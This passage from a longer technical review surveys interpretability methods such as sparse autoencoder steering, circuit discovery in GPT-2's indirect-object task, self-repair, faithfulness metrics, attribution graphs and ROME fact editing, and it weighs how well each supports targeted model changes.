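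Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They included changes in either direction and did not consider what the feature was supposed to mean. They report that this improved steering by 52.5% on average compared with the output score. After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero, and they conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the best steering features.

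That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The correlation is between average scores of whole SAEs, so it provides little evidence about whether a clearer feature steers better than a vaguer one in the same SAE. Keeping only strong features may also have made the SAEs more alike in how well they steer, which would weaken any correlation. The result from before this selection is easier to interpret, and by that result a good interpretability score gives a reason to expect only slightly better steering.

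### One feature, many effects

The output score comes from a single prompt, and a feature may behave differently in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure this. They studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three SAEs of about 65,000 features each. For every prompt in which a feature is active, they run the model once on the SAE's reconstruction and once on the same reconstruction without the feature, then subtract:

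Δ = logits without the feature − logits with it.

Using the SAE's reconstruction both with and without feature *j* keeps the SAE's error out of the comparison. Removing the feature changes the activation by −fⱼdⱼ, which has the same direction in every prompt, but the later layers can turn this into very different changes in the logits from one prompt to another.

Their copying task shows how removing the same feature can have different effects in different prompts. A prompt contains random words such as "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", continues with other words, and ends with "attorney impair georgia all berry". The correct next word is "enlarged". In another prompt it might be "apple", and a feature that helps with copying would be active in both. Removing that feature would lower the logit of "enlarged" in the first prompt and the logit of "apple" in the second. If we count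 only these two words and let each logit fall by 2, the effects are (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Their dot product is zero, so the effects are at right angles even though the researcher removed the same feature both times.

Attention is one possible explanation for this result. The feature could contribute to the query that a later head uses to find the earlier occurrence, while the value that the head retrieves comes from the prompt. In that case, no fixed direction in the logits would correspond to "copy".

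FEGA scales every effect Δ to length one and averages the dot products between all pairs. An average near 1 means that the effects point in nearly the same direction. If the average is low, FEGA tests for other patterns, such as effects that lie in only a few dimensions. It classifies effects without such a pattern as diffuse, and it leaves some features undefined because no test supports a description.

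Hoang and colleagues borrow two terms from programming. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, and a pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. They looked for pointer-like features in four tasks: copying, looking up a label for trigger words, applying made-up rules, and translating words (a mixed case, since it also needs vocabulary the model has already learned). They kept the features that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples, across nearly all its families of prompts.

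The model's accuracy depends on these features. On label-task prompts that the model had already answered correctly, ablating nine of the features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 random draws. In the copying task, ablating five features from the same SAE left accuracy at 65.1%, compared with 95.7% for the random sets. But hardly any of the pointer-like features had a consistent effect on the logits.

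| Effect of removing a feature | Pointer-like, all three SAEs | Value-like, ReLU SAE | Value-like, TopK SAE | Value-like, Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| A few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Another pattern | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Features counted | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

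TopK and Matryoshka are SAE designs that directly limit how many features can be active. The table leaves out the 45% of selected value-like features that had fewer than eight usable prompts.

A feature can therefore be causally important to a behaviour without being a reusable way to control it. Someone who knows the nine features for the label task can stop the model from doing the task by ablating them, but can't use them to make it give a chosen label, because the label comes from the prompt.

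For value-like features, FEGA's standard is stricter than many users need because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Removing a "France" feature might make the word "France" less likely every time, but make "Japan" more likely in one prompt and "Spanish" more likely in another. FEGA might well not find a single direction, though someone who only wanted to hear less about France would be satisfied. The variation matters more for the second of the five checks, which is that little else changes. The experiments cover one layer of a small model, with at most 64 prompts per feature. Removing a feature at its normal strength is also a gentler intervention than turning it up tenfold.

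### What a successful edit proves

Hoang and colleagues got their value-like features from RAVEL, a benchmark for editing one fact about something while leaving other facts alone. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. To make this edit, a researcher trains a mask that selects SAE features, copies their strengths from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris, and decodes the result. The score averages two parts, one for changing the chosen fact and one for preserving the others.

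Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on SAEs whose training was restricted. In some, the encoder or the decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values. In "soft-frozen" SAEs, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, fully trained SAEs of one design scored 0.72 and soft-frozen ones 0.73. SAEs with a frozen encoder scored 0.63, and those with a frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

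Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on editing, but only the soft-frozen baseline does. Soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. If a vector of length one has a component of 0.8 along its random starting direction, training can still give it a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, an overlap of 0.6 is far larger than two random directions would typically have.

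An edit that does nothing can score 0.5 overall, because it gets 0 for changing the fact and up to 1 for preserving the others. Fully trained SAEs score 0.22 above that baseline and fully frozen ones 0.07 to 0.13 above it, so training the SAE helps. The frozen SAEs' random directions still achieve some of the gain because the mask learns from examples of the edit and can select from more than 70,000 directions.

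A successful edit shows that this layer carries information about the country in a form that can be changed more or less separately from the language. A dictionary tied to random starting points did just as well, so the edit doesn't prove that the SAE has found the model's own units. That may not matter to a developer who only wants the edit, but much of the edit's success came from the mask, which needed labelled data for this particular change.

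Detection is even easier to get from random parts. When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best feature to classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language, SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity, the same as fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The team also tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The team presents these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

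### Directions defined by their effects

If the text that activates a direction is a poor guide to its effects, researchers can start from the effects instead. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a small change to the activation at each layer alters the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts. Combining that average with the model's last matrix gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's vector to the activation makes that token more likely, on average, at the same position or later in the text. The averaging keeps the effects a direction has across contexts and cancels much of the variation that FEGA measures.

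In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors and left the rest unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely next words in 88% of trials.

They then computed a difference-in-means vector for each concept by taking the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the part that 16 lens vectors could best reproduce, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. With both parts scaled to the same size, swaps using the lens part succeeded 59% of the time, and swaps using the remainder succeeded 5% of the time. The remainder's success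 rate fell to zero when they held the relevant lens readings fixed so that later layers couldn't restore the concept.

More than nine tenths of what distinguished a concept in the activations had almost no influence on whether the model named it. This is direct evidence from a large model that activations can predict a concept without controlling whether the model produces it, and it may help explain why steering with differences in means works so poorly.

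However, the outcome in these swaps was a word, and the lens vectors are by definition the directions that promote words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection was expected. The remainder may matter for other behaviour. When they asked the model to predict the next word of a passage in the past tense, its prediction matched the tense, although "past" never appeared in the lens. Editing the vector for "past" might therefore do little to change the tense in which the model writes.

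Even these vectors affect the model's output only under some conditions. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and added the "lightning" vector throughout the user's message. The model did not mention lightning until the point in its reply where it reported what it had detected. A test that checked only the earlier part of the reply would have missed the vector's effect.

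## Do circuits behave as their diagrams say?

A circuit includes the later layers that a list of features leaves out, so researchers can test its diagram by removing parts of the model. If the diagram is right, removing an essential part should stop the behaviour, and removing everything outside the diagram should leave the behaviour unchanged.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and was tiny even for 2022. It is now outdated, but researchers still look for circuits in roughly the same way.

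Circuit studies begin with a task narrow enough to score automatically. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

Each prompt then needs a partner that lacks whatever the task depends on but keeps everything else. Here the partner was the same sentence with three unrelated names. The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence indicates the right answer.

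The next step is to patch activations from the partner into the original run. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it can't distinguish a head that acts on the logits directly from one that acts through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as straight to the logits, and recomputes everything after that as usual. If the logit difference drops sharply, the route matters. They first found the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on back towards the input.

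Three heads in layers 9 and 10 account for most of the direct effect on the model's answer. At the last word of the prompt, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed 1,000 name tokens through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But these heads would copy "John" just as readily, so something must direct their attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which change the copying heads' queries so that the copying heads avoid the repeated name. The complete circuit has seven types of head.

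| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Uses that information, at the second "John", to find the first |
| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" straight to the first |
| S-inhibition | Carries the position and identity of "John" to the end of the prompt and turns the name movers away from it |
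| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The last step is to test the subgraph. Wang and colleagues kept all the MLPs and the circuit's 26 heads, at the positions where each head matters. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness score, the share of the model's performance it kept, was 87%.

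A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. If a model has two separate circuits for a task and either is enough, each will score 100% for faithfulness when tested alone. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. They agreed when the heads were chosen at random or one type at a time. When the researchers searched for heads whose removal would make the two disagree, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types, and nobody could say what the sets had in common.

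The circuit suggested a way to make the model err. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With "John" in the extra sentence instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. The prediction was still correct for a kind of prompt they had not used to find the circuit, although the model continued to get most of these prompts right.

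The circuit has since become a standard test case, so an AI agent that appears to discover it may simply be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main types of head and their roles, although the answer wrongly credits Anthropic with work done at Redwood Research.

### What happens when a head is missing

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which had contributed little before, compensated for most of the loss.

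Researchers call this self-repair. To measure it, they need to separate what a component contributes itself from what happens when it is gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the final activation as the sum of all the components' outputs, C₁ + C₂ + …. If w is the direction that the last step of the model reads to get the logit of the correct token, then component *i* has the direct effect

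DEᵢ = w · Cᵢ.

This counts only what the component writes towards the correct token, not any help it gives to later components. If nothing later reacted to a head, ablating it would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. The difference is the self-repair:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating the head reduces its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who relied on the ablation alone would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half its direct effect.

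Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of a single task. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The repair was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda found no simple rule, such as "late heads are repaired by 70%", that fit the data.

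Part of the repair involves no replacement at all. Before the last matrix, the model divides the final activation by a scaling factor S that grows with the activation's length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, where nothing else can react,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

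Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 (the logit and the effect are invented, but ratios of this size occur). The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, and warn against relying much on the exact number.

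Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit drops by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens.

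It is unclear why heads like the backup name movers exist. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's training, which randomly switched off parts of the network, had rewarded redundancy. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it also removes the signal that would make later heads do it. In support of this, they found that the backup heads start copying names when they receive the activations that the name movers normally read. They also point to evidence against this explanation, such as the fact that induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

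Self-repair makes circuits somewhat harder to find, but a few components matter so much more than the rest that most of them still stand out when an ablation understates their effect by half. It is a much bigger problem for changing a model. A developer who wanted GPT-2 small to stop completing these sentences would naturally remove the three heads that write the answer, but this would have almost no effect. She would then have to look for the backups, which show up only after the first ablation, and each further removal takes the model further from the states that occurred in training.

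### A score that depends on the test

The 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although their diagram consists of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially, and the median was well over 100% in the version that best matches the diagram. The score tended to fall when they replaced activations with ones from a single other prompt instead of an average, or ablated at every position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Averaging over more prompts gave higher scores.

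A circuit can score over 100% if it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, for instance because it leaves out components that lower the right name's logit. Such a score counts against the explanation, because the circuit is missing something that affects the behaviour.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2 (again invented). Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) ÷ 2, or 137.5%. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for individual prompts also varied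 widely in the real data. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it does, including any signal to later layers that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average over similar prompts keeps that signal and removes only the information about which name. The two tests therefore require the circuit to perform different tasks, and comparing them doesn't establish that one is right.

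Which circuit counts as correct can depend on the ablation method, as tests on a very small transformer showed. A program had compiled its weights from known code, so the correct circuit was known. The model needed one connection that carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection's activations to zero (zero ablation) therefore removes information the model needs, while replacing them with activations from another input changes nothing. Earlier work had scored three automatic methods that used replacement against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and they had seemed to fail. When scored against the circuit that replacement requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

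For control, the choice of what to ablate matters at least as much as the value that replaces it. The usual faithfulness test removes everything except the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. Someone who wants to suppress a behaviour does the opposite, removing the circuit and keeping everything else. Miller and colleagues list both as legitimate tests, but a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other. When the name movers are removed, for example, their backups take over. A faithfulness score of 87% therefore shows that the circuit is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the behaviour needs the circuit.

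### Circuits made of features

Attention heads are awkward to edit because one head may have many unrelated functions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They treated each feature as a node and included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes too, so the graph accounted for the entire computation.

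There are far too many features to patch one at a time. Marks and colleagues estimated each effect from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric *m* changes as a node's activation *a* changes:

effect ≈ (gradient of *m* at *a*) × (*a* on the partner prompt − *a* on the original prompt).

This needs only two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass for all the nodes together. The estimate is inaccurate where the metric doesn't change linearly. If a threshold lies between the two activations, the gradient at the starting point can be zero while the real effect is large. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two activations, which takes more computation but corrected most of the errors they saw in early layers.

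They tried this on agreement between subject and verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to match "athlete" and not "managers". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas with neurons as the nodes, about 1,500 were needed to account for half. This comparison favours features, because the error nodes are large, unexplained chunks of activation, and leaving out those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. But ablating just a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, which is the result that matters for suppressing a behaviour.

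To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues drew an even smaller circuit, with 86 nodes, for this kind of sentence. People can read it as an algorithm, but its faithfulness was 0.21. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others mark the end of the clause in between, and a third group makes the matching verb more likely.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a feature circuit to change a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels matched gender as well as profession, and the classifier mostly learned gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

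Their method, SHIFT, finds the circuit behind the classifier's answers. A person reads through the circuit's features, and SHIFT ablates those the person judges irrelevant to the task. The person needs no balanced data and doesn't have to know in advance what the classifier has picked up. The classifier can then be trained further on the original, biased data, with those features still ablated.

The table gives accuracy on balanced data. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the combinations of gender and profession. Answers that ignore gender would match it about 50% of the time.

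| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

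Concept bottleneck probing, a rival method, makes the classifier work from a list of named concepts. The methods in the last three rows used balanced data, an advantage SHIFT did not have. Even so, SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. The same approach with neurons did much worse, even when the neurons were chosen using balanced data.

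This is a better result than anything steering achieved in AxBench, and the task explains part of the difference. The classifier takes the model's activations as input, so removing the features that detect gender is enough, whether or not those features could also make a model write about gender. The edit also passed most of the checks for manipulation. The intended change was large, accuracy on the real task rose, and the test data contained combinations absent from the classifier's training data. But the experiment used one classifier on a model with 70 million parameters, and judging the features was easy because people know to look for gender bias.

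### Attribution graphs

Anthropic applied the same idea to much larger models. MLPs make this difficult because the effect of one feature on a later one through an MLP depends on everything else that is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than reconstructing the activation it receives. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from layer 3 can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of layer 3 and every later layer.

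Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model made of features. On an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. Small errors add up from layer to layer, which can lead the replacement to a different token.

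To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer, as one does when clamping an SAE feature, and freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors at the values they had in the original run. The output now matches the original exactly. What is more, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product of the source feature's activation and a fixed weight:

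A = a × w.

Apart from its threshold, the input to any feature is the sum of these products. If three earlier features contribute 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, it receives 1.3, and the contribution of each is visible. An attribution graph shows these links for one prompt. It can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically reducing the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

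The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it isn't evidence about the mechanism. Even a useless transcoder would match exactly, because the error terms would make up for everything it missed. To test the mechanism, researchers disturb a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. Ameisen and colleagues report that the responses were generally qualitatively consistent with the graph, with some deviations.

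The most striking of these experiments is in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model of October 2024. Asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote one ending in "rabbit", and the graph indicated that features for "rabbit" were already active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed those features at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they replaced them with a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". The model had apparently chosen its last word in advance and built the line towards it. Intervening in one place changed the whole line and left it readable, which most of the steering experiments failed to do.

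These examples worked, but the researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anyone who starts with a behaviour that needs changing will therefore usually end up without a usable graph.

Because attention is frozen, a graph also shows what a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name-mover heads attend. A graph of that prompt could show "Mary" being moved to the end of the sentence without showing why "John" wasn't. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a prompt where the model had to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, and they suspect that it acted through the attention patterns.

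A graph can also be wrong about the mechanism it does show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model that computes logical functions by known steps. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of direct links from the input and still reproduce the behaviour. The sparsity penalty can favour this shortcut because the intermediate features then don't have to be active. Suppose the model computes B from A and then C from B, while the graph has separate links from A to B and from A to C. According to the graph, suppressing B would leave C intact, but in the model C disappears too. The evidence from real language models is preliminary and consists of cases in which cross-layer and ordinary transcoders imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

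Other groups can now check such cases. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open-weight models and cautioned that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Which discovery methods hold up?

Until 2025, most researchers chose their own task and score for testing their circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It used GPT-2 small and three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters.

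They define faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where *m* is the difference between two logits and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. Instead of scoring one circuit, they have a method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot f against size. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards finding the components that help. Another is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which rewards behaving like the model, including the components that hurt. Anyone who wants to know the whole mechanism should prefer the second, on which 0 is perfect.

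Here are some results on the second score. "Attribution" is the gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues used, and the averaged version takes the gradient at several points.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution to nodes, averaged | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
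| Attribution to connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Attribution to connections, averaged | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Scoring connections worked much better than scoring whole components, partly because including a component brings in all its connections, needed or not. The averaged version did best overall across the tasks and models, although the simpler one did slightly better in two of the columns here. Methods that learn which connections to drop were competitive where it was feasible for the team to run them. Scores were worst on the science questions, the most realistic of the four tasks.

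The benchmark's results also support Miller and colleagues' findings. The benchmark tests circuits by patching from paired prompts. On GPT-2, attribution scored 0.03 when it also used paired prompts to find the circuit, and 0.29 when it used averages.

A good score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections, and in a normal model nobody knows which connections are right. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained an extra model to contain a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a real connection above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The method that did best overall scored 0.71 on this test, and a close relative of it scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually, which measures each effect exactly instead of estimating it, scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method is so slow that it was run on too few examples, and that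 the effects of removing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together. Self-repair would cause the second problem.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate one step of a calculation. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one. If the model does too, then replacing its "carry" with the one from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should make it answer 32 instead of 42. The most successful method was distributed alignment search, which uses the supposed steps as labels and trains directions to make swaps of this kind work. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. For example, Mueller and colleagues used the easier science questions to look for where Gemma-2-2B represents the position of the right answer in the list. Averaged over layers, swaps succeeded 76% of the time with the trained directions, 63% with neurons and 54% with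 SAE features. No method worked well for the carried one, and results on Gemma were at chance, which may be because the models don't carry at all.

A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries did well at finding circuits when they combined several methods or discarded components whose effects were unstable across cases. Entries improved at finding single steps by using more flexible, non-linear methods. Such methods can also fit more by accident, as the trained masks did with half-random SAEs, so these gains are harder to interpret.

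### When a circuit supports a targeted change

Every score in the benchmark, including the 87% for GPT-2, comes from the task its circuit was built for, so none of them measures how an edit would affect other behaviour. In GPT-2 small, two of the heads that detect the second "John" are induction heads, which also continue repeated sequences of all kinds. Removing them would interfere with the indirect-object task and presumably with much else, but the circuit's faithfulness score would not reflect those other effects. A developer has to make the edit in the complete model, which includes the backups, and measure other behaviour as well.

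By that standard, SHIFT is the clearest success. The classifier read its answer from one place, a person could recognise the unwanted features, and ablating them removed the model's use of gender without damaging the rest of the task. The rhyme experiment was nearly as successful, but only for a single line of verse. Nobody tried to make the indirect-object circuit do anything useful. Removing its main heads failed to disable it, so it is hard to see how the diagram alone would have guided an edit.

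Tracing a circuit is worth the effort when balanced training data is unavailable, or when people can't tell what the model has wrongly learned until they see it among the features. With balanced data, training a better classifier is simpler, and the one Marks and colleagues trained this way did slightly better than SHIFT for the worst-off group.

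## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

A single fact seems easier to edit than a behaviour such as avoiding a repeated name, because it has one right answer and the model might store it in one place. If so, a developer could correct an outdated fact by finding that place and changing a few weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed causal tracing to find the fact and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to change it.

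### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and answers "Seattle", and the researcher records every activation. In the second, she adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The third run has the same noise, but she restores one activation, at one layer and position, to its value from the first run. Everything after that point proceeds as usual. The activation's effect is

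P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject ("Needle") at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

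### The ROME edit

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations that "Space Needle" produces, and the value Wk is what the MLP then adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a matrix that returns a new value v\* for the key k\*. It gets k\* by averaging the key over texts that end in the subject's name. It finds v\* by gradient descent, searching for an output that makes the whole model answer "Paris" without much changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". The edit is then

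Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C is estimated from Wikipedia and records which directions keys usually take. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, as intended.

The edit also changes the output for any other key k by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, a key whose dot product with k\* is 0.3 receives 30% of the change meant for the Space Needle, and a key at right angles to k\* receives none. The factor C⁻¹ keeps these errors small on average over ordinary text, but it can't remove them all.

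Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false statements for a model to adopt. The first two columns show how often the new answer is more probable than the old one. The third shows how often the old answer is still more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
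| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer. On average, its edits generalised best around the layers that causal tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the facts were stored.

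### Checking fact by fact

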